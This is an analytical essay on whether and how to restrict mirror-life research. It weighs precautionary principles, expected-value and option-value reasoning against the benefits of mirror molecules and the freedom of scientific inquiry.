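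Precaution therefore needs a knowledge condition that excludes far-fetched threats. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that everyone working on the principle seems to agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility. David Resnik, a bioethicist, adds that a plausible threat may still be improbable, because plausibility depends on scientific arguments, such as the threat's coherence with what is already known or its similarity to known cases. The danger from mirror bacteria meets this standard, since the argument for it starts from established facts about handedness and proceeds by analogy with invasive species and immune disorders. Nobody has comparable evidence for a natural mirror plague.

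### Gardiner's conditions

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher at the University of Washington, proposed a version of the precautionary principle in 2006 that is stricter than Rio but would apply much less often than Wingspread. It uses the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Gardiner's example, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, most people would choose B.

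As a general rule, maximin is far too timid. Suppose that one option yields 7 or 6 units of benefit, depending on how things turn out, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody can reliably say how likely the outcomes are.
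2. The people deciding care little about what they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees them.
3. The other options have outcomes that nobody could accept.
4. The threats are realistic.

The conditions give different results for the three things that people might restrict.

| Condition | Creating a mirror organism | Enabling research | All of mirror biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reliable probabilities | Holds | Holds | Fails for most work, whose risks resemble those of ordinary chemistry |
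| Little to gain | Mostly holds | Disputed | Fails |
| Unacceptable worst outcome | Holds, though its extent is disputed | Disputed, since it depends on somebody taking further steps | Fails for most work |
| Realistic threat | Holds, though its timing is disputed | Disputed, and varies with the component | Fails for most work |

The condition on probabilities is the easiest to meet for mirror organisms, because the available evidence supports no figure for the chance of a catastrophe. Sunstein objects that complete uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that officials can often at least say that a risk lies between, for example, 1 and 5 per cent. If someone could defend such a range for mirror life, this condition would hold only partly. But *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* argues that people may reasonably give extra weight to worse possibilities even when they know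 the odds. Better estimates would therefore weaken the case for looking only at the worst outcome, but they would not remove the case for precaution.

The condition on gains is the clearest difference between building a mirror organism and doing the research that would enable it. The best evidence that the gains from a mirror organism are small enough to forgo is that Adamala, Glass and others who had most wanted to build one gave up the idea. The cautious option is also acceptable, because it guarantees that the world stays as it is, without mirror organisms. But if enabling research were restricted, patients might lose medicines and chemists would lose a productive line of work, and Zhu, for one, plainly cares about these things.

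The economist Jonathan Aldred argues that the condition can be met even when the gains are large. He reads "caring little" as meaning that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. On that reading, the loss of a promising drug would not count against avoiding a global catastrophe. But the condition would then be easy to meet in any debate about catastrophe, and it would no longer provide the protection against excessive caution that Gardiner wanted. Gardiner's original reading seems better.

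Sunstein objects instead that Gardiner's rule is trivial where it works. If a society can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for a dollar, it should pay the dollar, and it needs no philosophical principle to see that. This is nearly right for mirror organisms, and it helps explain why few scientists openly favour making one. Choices become hard when caution means giving up a lot, but the rule no longer applies to those cases. Advocates of wider restrictions therefore cannot justify them by pointing to the easy case.

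The maximin argument also assumes that the cautious option avoids the worst outcome. If one country refrained from making mirror life and another went ahead, the first country would still face the catastrophe. Its worst outcome would be the same whether or not it refrained, so maximin would give it no reason to hold back. Making the catastrophe less likely would be a reason, but maximin doesn't take likelihood into account. The rule therefore gives much stronger support to a restriction that all capable countries observe than to one country acting alone.

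A related rule, minimax regret, favours the option with the smallest possible regret in the worst case, where regret is how much better another choice would have turned out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a mirror organism would be worth 10 if it proved harmless and −1,000 if it proved dangerous, and that not making one is worth 0. Making a dangerous one would leave a regret of 1,000, and passing up a harmless one would leave a regret of 10, so this rule also favours not making it. Its supporters like it because it gives some weight to lost benefits. It would be less favourable than maximin to restrictions on medically useful components, where a lost benefit of several hundred would count.

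*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that people have many precautionary practices and that no single rule covers them all. This is a fair criticism of Gardiner's attempt to find the core of the idea, but his conditions are still useful for checking whether a case for caution depends on giving up something valuable.

### Catastrophe and ruin

Sunstein rejects strong precaution in general but has defended it for the worst harms. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) recommends precautions against the worst outcome when catastrophe is possible, for three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters, politicians may delay without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and probabilities are sometimes unavailable.

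All three reasons bear on mirror life. The second is especially relevant because the danger is usually estimated to be ten to thirty years away, well beyond the next election. But a distant danger also leaves time to learn, and some delay is reasonable. Sunstein's later test is whether the worst case under one option is much worse than under the other, whether the options offer roughly similar gains, and whether caution would avoid very large losses. A halt to creating mirror organisms does well on this test, but a halt to all mirror chemistry would do badly.

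Sunstein also worries about the combined cost of precautions. He imagines a society facing as many as a thousand potential catastrophes of unknown probability, each of which it could remove at a high cost. A society that followed maximin might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for more likely harms. Ellington ranks mirror life low among threats to humanity, which is similarly a good reason not to spend heavily on it before dealing with ordinary pathogens. The ranking is a much weaker reason to permit the creation of a mirror organism, because refraining means giving up very little and takes no money from anything else.

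Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and four co-authors went further in a 2014 paper, arguing that people should never accept a risk of total ruin in exchange for ordinary gains. The central idea, according to LSE's *Risky Business*, is that a ruined system cannot recover. A gambler who loses half a fortune can win it back, but one who goes bankrupt can no longer play.

Repeating an activity that carries a small risk of ruin increases the total risk. If the activity has a probability *p* of causing ruin each year, the probability of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At one chance in a thousand per year, the probability of ruin within a thousand years is about 63 per cent, yet someone who considered each year separately would find the risk acceptable every time. Mirror bacteria would pose the same problem if many laboratories eventually kept them, as they now keep ordinary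 bacteria, and each regarded its own chance of an accident as negligible.

How well the argument fits mirror life depends on whether the harm would be ruin. A mirror bacterium that spread through soils and seas and infected most large organisms would cause ruin. One that survived only in a few unusual habitats would cause permanent damage but not ruin, because people could still recover. The first outcome is uncertain but realistic enough to take seriously.

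The ruin argument's knowledge condition is also weak. Sunstein quotes Taleb and colleagues as saying that a lack of observed harm does not show that there are no hidden risks. That is true of almost everything new. Unless the route to ruin must be scientifically credible, the argument becomes Manson's catastrophe principle again. For mirror life, biologists can describe a specific route and say which parts of it are well supported. The route was much vaguer for genetically modified crops, to which Taleb and colleagues had applied their argument.

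### A check against genetically modified crops

If the precautionary principle condemned every new kind of organism, it would give us little guidance on mirror life in particular. Genetically modified crops are a good test of this because many people have used the principle against them. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk and potential catastrophe*, an essay on the website of Rupert Read, one of Taleb's co-authors, praises a decision by the Supreme Court of the Philippines that relied on the principle to stop such crops. The court reversed the decision in 2016 after finding that the case had become moot.

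The crops largely fail to meet Gardiner's conditions. The "little to gain" condition fails because cheaper and more nutritious food would matter a great deal to people in extreme poverty. There was also no credible route to global catastrophe. A modified maize plant has ordinary handedness, so insects can eat it and viruses can infect it. Farmers could also begin with small plots and stop if something went wrong, while scientists collected the missing evidence. A mirror bacterium, by contrast, would offer modest gains, would probably escape most of its natural enemies, and might be impossible to stop once released.

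Some modified organisms come closer to meeting the conditions than others. Turner and Hartzell mention the worry that modified salmon might escape from fish farms. A fish that bred in the wild would be harder to recall than a crop, so caution about it would be more reasonable, though predators, parasites and diseases could still affect it. Whether an organism meets the conditions thus depends on its features, not on whether it was made in a laboratory.

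In 2006, Gardiner thought a reasonable case could be made that genetically modified crops met his conditions. Sunstein says in 2024 that this example and nuclear power look "badly out of date", and he treats them as a warning about applying such arguments to specific problems. Someone could therefore argue that the example of mirror life will look equally dated in eighteen years. The warning is worth heeding, particularly for the claim that the threat is realistic. But Gardiner's mistake was partly about the gains from the crops, which were already visible in 2006, whereas the people best placed to see the gains from mirror organisms have mostly concluded that they can do without them.

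### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's most famous objection is that the strong principle gives no guidance, because it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002) takes the strong principle to require regulation whenever there is a plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. But regulation creates risks too. Strict drug testing protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

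The cost of a rule can itself lead to deaths, because poorer societies are less healthy. Sunstein's example is a proposal to tighten the US limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved anywhere from six to more than a hundred lives annually. Some economists estimated that every $7 million of regulatory spending leads to one additional death, while others put the figure as high as $50 million. At $7 million per death, the rule would have led to nearly 30 deaths a year, more than it prevented if it saved only six lives. A regulator who had to avoid every possible harm could neither adopt the new limit nor keep the old one.

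He thinks people overlook this because they notice some risks and ignore others. They fear losses more than they value gains, trust nature too much, and pay attention to whatever comes easily to mind. These tendencies could affect the mirror life debate, since it is easier to picture a bacterium that no immune system can detect than the unidentified patients who would suffer because nobody developed a mirror drug.

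His objection is strong against the version he describes, but the economist Alan Randall replies that hardly anyone holds that version. It assumes that any risk triggers the principle, whereas most formulations require a severe one, and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal, which they usually are not. Randall's reply works for the Rio and Gardiner formulations. It is less convincing for Wingspread's, whose damage condition covers any threat of harm.

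Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, offers a more thorough answer. He accepts Manson's three parts but requires them to fit together, a demand he calls proportionality. According to a review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, proportionality has two requirements. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not recommend both for and against the same precaution. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test. Sunstein's strong principle fails that test, so on Steel's account regulators should never have used it. They should instead raise the damage condition or the knowledge condition until the contradictions disappear.

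One version of the precautionary principle that Steel favours would restrict or phase out any activity that could cause a catastrophe in a scientifically plausible way. Creating a mirror organism qualifies. Under the consistency test, a halt to creating one must not itself plausibly cause a catastrophe. Losing medicines would not be a catastrophe, and most mirror drugs do not need the organism. Losing the chance to study the organism for defence is a more serious candidate, but that study would itself introduce the danger. A halt therefore passes the test, and the paralysis Sunstein describes does not arise.

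Proportionality does not always favour the least burdensome precaution, because its efficiency requirement compares only precautions that would work. If a halt to the final step would fail because someone could take that step in secret once all the components existed, a more burdensome rule that also restricted some components might be justified. Anyone who argues for the wider rule has to show that it would delay a secret effort and would not itself cause catastrophic harm.

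Steel also looked at cases in which critics said precaution had gone too far. He found governments had often not regulated at all, and most of the rules they did adopt were mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. Delayed action had done much more damage. This gives some support to acting early, but his cases mostly concern products already on sale. A restriction on research may prevent discoveries, and those losses would not appear in the historical record.

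### When precaution counts against a restriction

Precaution can also support freedom to do research. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, notes in its work on the energy transition that failing to use a technology may cause major long-term harm. In mirror biology, that harm could include the loss of medicines. Fady told Ireland that people in biomedicine and biotechnology worry about stifling important innovations, while people who work on biosecurity tend to be more cautious. If a ban covered all mirror molecules, some of the harm would fall on patients who might have benefited from them and had no say in the decision. That would be objectionable under the Wingspread Statement, which treats any threat to human health as a reason for precaution and calls for affected parties to take part in decisions.

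The stronger objection to a broad restriction is that it could leave people less prepared for a mirror organism. If a hostile group or a careless laboratory made a mirror bacterium despite a moratorium, people would want to know how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, how to detect the organism and which treatments might work. A restriction that had stopped immunologists from studying mirror molecules would have made the catastrophe worse. By Steel's consistency test, a precaution against mirror life should not forbid that work.

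Braza's *What is mirror life?*, an essay for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, supports an international moratorium but warns that "precaution without engagement becomes naivety", since declaring the subject taboo will not stop people elsewhere. It calls for governments to use the time to develop safety standards, enforceable oversight and ways of detecting mirror organisms, and to pursue basic research on immune responses that does not involve making a complete organism. This is more demanding than a ban alone, because somebody must also pay for the preparation. It is probably the better reading of precaution, because a moratorium without preparation would leave people just as vulnerable if it failed.

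Preparedness cannot justify every kind of research. Relman's objection to making a mirror organism for practice still stands, and some work short of that could also help someone who wanted to make one. A precautionary rule therefore needs to include Fady and colleagues' distinction between research that prepares people and research that brings the danger closer.

The possibility of deliberate misuse makes the balance harder to judge. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a reply to Evans and colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology, praises their procedure as a way for legitimate researchers to debate which activities are acceptable, but objects that it takes too little account of people who might develop and release mirror organisms on purpose. Such people would ignore both decision points and moratoria. The risk they pose is a reason to keep studying defences, but also to avoid publishing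 or building things that would make their work easier. The precautionary principle supports both aims, so when an experiment would help both defenders and attackers, the principle can't settle whether to allow it until someone has judged how much it would help each.

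## Weighing costs, benefits and the value of waiting

The usual way to judge a restriction on research is to compare the harm it would prevent with the benefits that would be lost. For mirror life, the benefits lost depend mostly on whether the restriction covers only mirror organisms or also mirror molecules.

### What mirror molecules offer

Mirror molecules are medically attractive mainly because they last longer in the body. The body's enzymes can break down an ordinary protein drug within minutes, which makes it hard to treat chronic illness cheaply and conveniently. These enzymes do not recognise the mirror form, so it can keep working for much longer. Michael Kay, a University of Utah biochemist who signed the 2024 warning and develops such drugs, explained this in an interview with the university.

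One drug of this kind, etelcalcetide (Parsabiv), is already on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it on 7 February 2017 for adults on dialysis whose kidney disease has made their parathyroid glands overactive. Seven of its eight amino acids are right-handed, which protects it from breakdown, according to *2017 FDA Peptide Harvest*, a review of that year's approvals. Chemists make it by ordinary synthesis, without any mirror organism. But the molecule is very small, so this is weak evidence that they could make large mirror proteins as easily.

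Other uses are at an earlier stage. Kay wrote in Undark's *Reflecting on the Risks of ‘Mirror Life’* (2025) that his laboratory is working on mirror peptides against Nipah and Hendra, two closely related viruses that could cause deadly pandemics. The UK roundtable discussed mirror versions of the peptides that organisms make to fight bacteria, which might slow the evolution of antibiotic resistance. Participants also identified uses outside medicine, according to the Government Office for Science. Mirror DNA could store data durably, and some mirrored materials are stronger or interact with light in useful ways.

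The medical benefit of mirror molecules has been modest so far. *Mirror-Peptidizer*, a paper on designing mirror-peptide drugs by computer, says that researchers have developed only a few mirror peptides in the nearly thirty years since the first report of the standard method for finding them. That method requires chemists to make a mirror copy of the protein the drug targets. The paper's software avoids this step, which may speed up progress. Restricting mirror molecules would mostly mean losing drugs that nobody has invented yet, and nobody can say how many.

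Mirror molecules are also useful for studying why life came to use left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Chemists can compare how the two forms behave without making anything alive.

### What a living mirror cell would add

The largest claims about the benefits of mirror organisms came before the 2024 warning. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, George Church and Ed Regis imagined in *Regenesis* a separate industrial biology whose organisms would neither catch infections nor decay. Kate Adamala and John Glass wrote in The Scientist that they had hoped to study living cells with much less contamination from ordinary ones.

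Some scientists still argue for such benefits. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, describes a talk to the country's Biophysical Society in which a researcher named Aoki listed new drugs, antibodies that enzymes could not break down, and mirror silk. Aoki estimated their economic value and said that making mirror life would greatly speed up work on them.

Nearly everything on Aoki's list is a molecule or a material made of molecules. A living mirror cell would make these things faster or more cheaply, which is a real but smaller advantage than making something otherwise impossible. Kay agrees that mirror bacteria could make large-scale production much more efficient.

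Adamala and colleagues call the foreseeable benefits of mirror bacteria "limited" because chemists can make mirror molecules by other means. They say the same of a more speculative idea, using mirror cells as living treatments. Adamala went further, telling Nature that mirror biology has no benefit that "couldn't be achieved other ways with normal biology", as Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life* reported. That claim is too strong if "mirror biology" includes mirror molecules. The drug etelcalcetide, for example, resists breakdown because its amino acids are mirrored. She and Glass wrote more cautiously in The Scientist that it was not clear to them that mirror life offered any unique benefit.

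The most concrete challenge to this claim is the UK roundtable's point that chemistry cannot yet supply enough of some promising mirror molecules. That is true, but no mirror organism could supply them now either, so the fair comparison is with the chemistry of ten or thirty years' time. Kay points out that better chemical synthesis would bring a mirror cell closer and also leave less reason to build one. By the time anyone could make a mirror bacterium, there might be little need to use it to produce these molecules.

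Another challenge is that nobody can list unforeseen benefits. Adamala and Glass themselves say that many breakthroughs in their field were surprises that would not have happened without freedom to explore. A mirror cell might produce surprises too, but according to Adamala and colleagues, it should behave just like an ordinary cell in isolation. Most of what would be new about it is therefore how it interacts, or fails to interact, with ordinary life, which is also the source of the danger. A mirror cell would also probably reveal little about the origin of handedness, because it would mainly confirm that life of the opposite handedness can work.

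Some of the people making these judgements have a stake in them. Sebastian Oehm, who also signed the warning, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are "very useful and not very dangerous" and that mirror bacteria are the reverse. Oehm co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, and Kay develops mirror drugs, so both would benefit if regulators restricted mirror bacteria but not mirror molecules. But cheap production by mirror bacteria could also help their work, and both are willing to do without it.

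### The expected-value test

The standard way to compare a small chance of a great harm with a likelier benefit is to multiply each outcome by its probability. A restriction passes this test if

*Δp* × *L* > *B*

where *Δp* is the amount by which the restriction lowers the probability of catastrophe, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *B* is the benefit given up. The two sides must be in the same units, such as lives.

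Suppose, with invented figures, that making a mirror organism would add a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected loss would be 8,000 deaths, which is an average, since almost certainly nobody would die but there is a tiny chance that everybody would. If the organism would save fewer than 8,000 lives that could not be saved another way, this comparison supports a restriction.

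Mirror molecules cannot reproduce, so stopping work on an ordinary mirror drug would hardly change the probability of catastrophe but would deprive patients of the drug.

Enabling research is harder to judge, because its expected harm depends on what other people do next. Suppose that a new component would save 2,000 lives by making drugs cheaper, and keep the invented figure of 8,000 expected deaths if somebody goes on to make an organism. If the component raises the chance of that by 10 percentage points, it adds 800 expected deaths and the test favours allowing it. If it raises the chance by 50 points, it adds 4,000 and the test favours a restriction. Two people who agree about how dangerous mirror life is could therefore still disagree about restricting the component, because they estimate that increase differently.

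The test counts only the danger that a restriction would remove. If another laboratory would do the same work anyway, a restriction might only delay the danger. The UK roundtable concluded that halting all mirror-life research would weaken the country's ability to manage the risks.

### A probability nobody can measure

The example above depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-million figure, which has no evidence behind it. The next table shows the expected deaths for other invented probabilities, and for a smaller catastrophe that kills ten million people.

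| Added probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths if 8 billion die | Expected deaths if 10 million die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 0.01 |

If a restriction led to 1,000 deaths through lost medicines, it would pass the test in three of the six cases and fail in the other three. Biologists cannot yet tell which row or column is right.

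The professionals who would oversee such work are also uncertain. At the workshop that David Gillum and others organised, 125 people, including biosafety officers, scientists, ethicists and congressional staff, took part in live polls. Asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 36 per cent chose "don't know", the most common answer, and nobody chose "not risky at all", according to the University of Kent. Asked whether it was time to prohibit work that aims to make such organisms, 42 per cent were unsure, 31 per cent said no and 27 per cent said yes. Kay also thinks there is too little information for a definitive estimate.

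In *moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, an online essay from the week after the Science article, the risk researcher David Manheim put the risk at about 10 per cent. He had thought it was effectively zero before he read the technical report, and he expected his estimate to change greatly. The figure is roughly the chance that mirror bacteria would be a global threat if somebody made them, so it still has to be multiplied by the chance of a release. If that chance were one in a thousand, a number chosen only for illustration, the overall probability would be one in ten thousand. That would mean 800,000 expected deaths if everyone died, or 1,000 if ten million people did.

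Manheim did not go higher partly because earlier alarms had faded. He mentions "grey goo", tiny machines that would copy themselves without limit, and the hole in the ozone layer. Grey goo is a fair example, but the ozone hole is harder to use as an argument for waiting, because the damage was real and governments dealt with it by restricting the chemicals that caused it.

A regulator who is unsure which of several risk estimates is right should average them, weighted by how likely each is to be right. The highest estimate usually accounts for most of that average. If a regulator is 99 per cent sure that the added probability of catastrophe is one in a billion, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is one in a thousand, the average is about one in 100,000. That means 80,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill everyone. To rely on the lower figure, the regulator would have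 to be much more than 99 per cent sure that the worried scientists are wrong, which is hard to justify without a decisive experiment.

Policymakers can also ask how low the probability of catastrophe would have to be for the work to be worth doing, rather than estimate the probability itself. If a mirror organism would save 1,000 lives and the worst case would kill everyone, the probability would have to be below one in eight million. If the worst case would kill ten million people, it would have to be below one in ten thousand. Sceptics such as Andrew Ellington might reasonably believe that the risk is below one in ten thousand, but it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that it is below one in eight million. If chemists could save the same 1,000 lives without the organism, making the organism would add no benefit, and no level of risk would be acceptable.

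### The value of waiting

The calculation so far compares going ahead now with never going ahead. There is often a third option, which is to wait and learn more. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 in work on the environment, and the French economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. They argued that an irreversible decision has a further drawback, because it gives up the chance to use what people learn later.

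Suppose that a project gains 10 with probability 0.99 and loses 500 with probability 0.01. The numbers are again invented. Going ahead now is worth

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 9.9 − 5 = 4.9

This is positive, so the simple test favours going ahead. Now suppose that people could wait for a reliable answer about whether the project is dangerous, and that the delay would reduce the value of any gains to 0.95 of what they would be today. If the answer was reassuring they would go ahead and gain 9.5. If it was not, they would stop and lose nothing. Waiting is worth

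0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 0 ≈ 9.4

So waiting is worth nearly twice as much as acting now, even though the project will probably turn out to be safe. Almost all the extra value comes from avoiding the rare disaster.

Waiting loses its advantage if people learn nothing in the meantime. They would face the same gamble later, and discounting would reduce its value to 0.95 × 4.9, or about 4.7, slightly less than the 4.9 from going ahead at once.

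Most real evidence falls between these extremes. Suppose a study never raises a false alarm but detects only half of the dangerous projects. Waiting for it is worth 0.95 × (9.9 − 2.5), or about 7.0, which is still more than 4.9. Here, waiting is the better choice if the study detects even slightly more than one dangerous project in twenty. Weak evidence can be worth waiting for when the possible loss is large and the delay reduces the benefit only slightly.

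Delay can also reduce the gains. If it halved them, waiting for a perfect answer would be worth 4.95, almost the same as acting now. A long delay to a drug for a fatal disease could easily halve the gains, because patients who would have benefited would die in the meantime.

Option value also counts against a permanent ban. If the chance of disaster in the example were 3 per cent, going ahead now would be worth 9.7 − 15, or −5.3, so the simple test would reject the project. A ban would be worth zero, while waiting for a reliable answer would be worth about 9.2. This is one way to make sense of Evans and colleagues' worry that permanently banning a technology which could do good as well as harm might itself be harmful. A moratorium keeps the option open, provided that its conditions for ending can be met.

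### Waiting to build and waiting to restrict

Supporters of a moratorium on mirror life want scientists to wait before building a mirror organism, while some critics want governments to wait before restricting research. People on both sides say there is time to wait, and both positions appeal to the value of learning more. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a pharmaceutical company, thought the risks worth considering but said that "we should not restrict research too early", according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

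The argument from irreversibility is much stronger for waiting to build a mirror bacterium, because a government can lift a moratorium but nobody could recall the bacterium once it was established. According to the National Academies, Alta Charo told the Washington workshop that US regulators mostly let foods go straight to market and withdraw them if a problem appears, whereas new drugs need approval first. The approach for foods works only if somebody can notice the harm in time and withdraw the product.

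Restrictions can do lasting damage too. Researchers who leave a field may not return, and a patient who dies before a drug arrives cannot benefit from it. A halt to making mirror organisms would do very little of this damage, since nobody appears to be trying to make them. Restricting enabling research would do more, and Klussmann's warning applies more strongly there.

A later restriction is also likely to harm more people and meet more resistance, because companies and careers may by then rely on the technique. Kay wants to settle which lines of research are responsible "before anyone's livelihood depends on this". Oehm adds that if people wait too long to discuss it, "the research will have already been done". Waiting to restrict research can therefore preserve some options but remove the chance to decide whether it should be done.

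Other people's work continues during the delay. BBC Science Focus quotes the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board as saying that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, widening the range of people who might try. The danger stays the same during the delay in the worked example, but in reality it may grow unless the moratorium covers everyone who would otherwise go ahead.

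Waiting is unlikely to give an answer as reliable as the one in the worked example, because the most informative test would require the mirror organism itself. But studies of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules could supply partial evidence, and even that could justify a delay that does little harm. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants for work on immune responses and on which antibiotics would still be effective. If nobody did such work during a moratorium, waiting would produce no new evidence.

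Manheim, crediting the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that this evidence will probably lower the estimate. If 10 per cent is sound and the truth eventually comes out, the estimate will fall to zero nine times in ten and rise to certainty once. Most new fears should therefore fade. This is no reason to lower the estimate today, because the small chance of a large rise balances the large chance of a small fall. It is a reason to do the research, which would most likely show that scientists could relax some of the restrictions. Those who want mirror biology to flourish have as much to gain from that research as anyone.

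Ting Zhu first responded to the 2024 warning in an interview with Chemistry World, supporting a "cautious approach" and saying that nobody should create living organisms of either handedness "without ensuring total safety". Taken literally, that standard is stricter than any calculation of option value would set, because no amount of evidence can ensure total safety.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

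A well-known weakness of the expected-value test is that a large enough possible loss outweighs any benefit, however unlikely the loss is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this in 2009 with a mugger who has no weapon but promises to return the next day with a huge reward if the victim hands over a wallet. The victim is nearly certain that this is a lie, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until even a tiny chance of receiving it seems worth more than the wallet. In the same way, anyone could stop any experiment by describing a terrible enough accident. If a distant possibility is enough to halt mirror life research, the objection goes, it should also halt much of biology, chemistry and computing.

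One reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon suggested one in ten thousand, roughly the chance that a healthy man of fifty-six would die within the day, which such men do not worry about. But anyone can get under a threshold by dividing up the risk. Ten laboratories that each created a risk of one in twenty thousand would all be free to continue, although their combined risk would be about one in two thousand. A threshold would also not settle the dispute over mirror life, because Manheim's estimate and the invented chance of release give a risk of exactly one in ten thousand, and slightly different guesses could put it above or below the threshold.

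The size of the stakes also matters. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to less than a hundred-thousandth of an expected death, which almost any benefit outweighs. Tiny probabilities dominate the calculation only when the possible loss is unlimited or nearly so. Counting ten quadrillion possible future people as well would raise the figure to about ten expected deaths. Including future generations therefore strengthens the case for restriction but also makes it more vulnerable to the problem illustrated by Bostrom's mugger.

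A better reply is that the two probabilities differ in kind. A sensible precautionary rule excludes bare possibilities like the mugger's promise, which has no more support than the opposite claim that the mugger will punish greedy people. Critics dispute how much the evidence about mirror bacteria proves, but they can examine it and run further tests, which nobody could do with the promise.

Halting mirror life research would not commit people to halting other research either. According to the reply to Evans and colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology, every other area of dangerous technology has several layers of protection that can limit the harm done by people who break the rules. That is probably too strong, since it is not obvious that anyone could limit the harm from a nuclear war. Michael Imperiale told the Washington workshop that nuclear weapons might be the closest comparison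 for assessing threats to human existence. Still, most research has no plausible route to a catastrophe of that size, so few other cases would be similar.

Imperiale had offered the workshop a set of questions for high-risk experiments: whether the work would clearly benefit humanity, whether a less risky approach could answer the same question, and whether scientists could do the work safely. Gerald Epstein of RAND objected that this was not enough "if the risk is credibly ending multicellular life on Earth". Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify a risk that was clearly catastrophic and life-ending. But Epstein said "credibly" and Imperiale "clearly", and much of the dispute concerns risks that are credible but not clear. Refusing to weigh benefits whenever someone could tell a credible story about the end of life would bring back the problem of Pascal's mugging, while waiting until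 the danger was clear might mean waiting until somebody had made the organism.

For mirror organisms, the second of Imperiale's questions matters most. If chemists can get nearly all the benefits in another way, a modest and believable risk is enough to outweigh the rest, so policymakers do not need to multiply a tiny probability by a vast loss. This reasoning does not apply to enabling research, because a component that would make useful drugs cheaper has a real benefit. Pointing to eight billion lives does not show that restricting such a component would make anyone safer.

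## The freedom of scientific inquiry and its limits

Someone who fears a catastrophe can weigh it against the drugs and discoveries that a restriction would prevent. But some scientists object to restrictions because they think people should be free to investigate nature, and that a government needs a very good reason to stop them even when the work would produce nothing useful. They do not always say which freedom they mean. Bayertz (2006), in *Three Arguments For Scientific Freedom*, found that each of the three classic arguments relies on a different understanding of that freedom. An argument that protects one part of scientists' work may therefore not protect another.

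### What a restriction would take from scientists

Freedom of scientific inquiry includes the freedom to ask and think about questions, do experiments, publish results and seek funding. A halt to making mirror organisms would affect some of these freedoms much more than others.

A restriction on making mirror cells would barely limit the freedom to ask questions and think. Anyone could still simulate parts of a mirror bacterium on a computer, argue about how it would fare in soil, or write that the danger is exaggerated. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) called for more such discussion. Some questions would go unanswered, including whether a mirror cell would live at all, but medical researchers already accept the same limit when an answer would require an experiment that might kill volunteers.

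A ban on creating mirror organisms would limit the freedom to experiment, but only by ruling out that experiment and the projects that aim at it. Chemists could still make mirror proteins and test them on cells. A restriction on enabling research would take away much more freedom, because many chemists want the components but have no interest in making an organism.

A halt to the final step would also leave publication unrestricted, since there would be no results to suppress. But if enabling research on a component is restricted because others could misuse the method, the same reason applies to the paper that describes the method.

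Scientists have a weaker claim to funding than to other freedoms of inquiry. Funders routinely turn down proposals, and a rejected applicant has not lost a right. A funder that rules out a whole aim before anyone has written a proposal, as the Sloan Foundation did, goes a little further, but applicants can still look for money elsewhere. If all the large funders refused a project on the scale of the Human Genome Project, the effect would be much like a ban, because there may be no other source of money.

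The US policy of July 2026 refuses funding and also penalizes people who break its rules. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, they can lose their federal funding and eligibility for new federal grants in the life sciences for five years. The penalty could therefore stop research that has nothing to do with mirror life.

### Why societies protect inquiry

In *On Liberty* (1859), the best-known defence of open discussion, John Stuart Mill argued that a silenced opinion may be true, or partly true, and that even a true opinion becomes an empty slogan if nobody may dispute it. This is a strong reason to protect debate about mirror life. David Perrin and Andrew Ellington may be right that the warning exaggerates the danger, and other scientists would take longer to find out if expressing doubt could damage a career.

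But Mill was defending opinions, and he added that "no one pretends that actions should be as free as opinions". He thought newspapers should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Making a mirror organism is an action, and Mill allowed society to interfere with actions to prevent harm to others. His defence of free opinion therefore covers only the debate about whether to make one.

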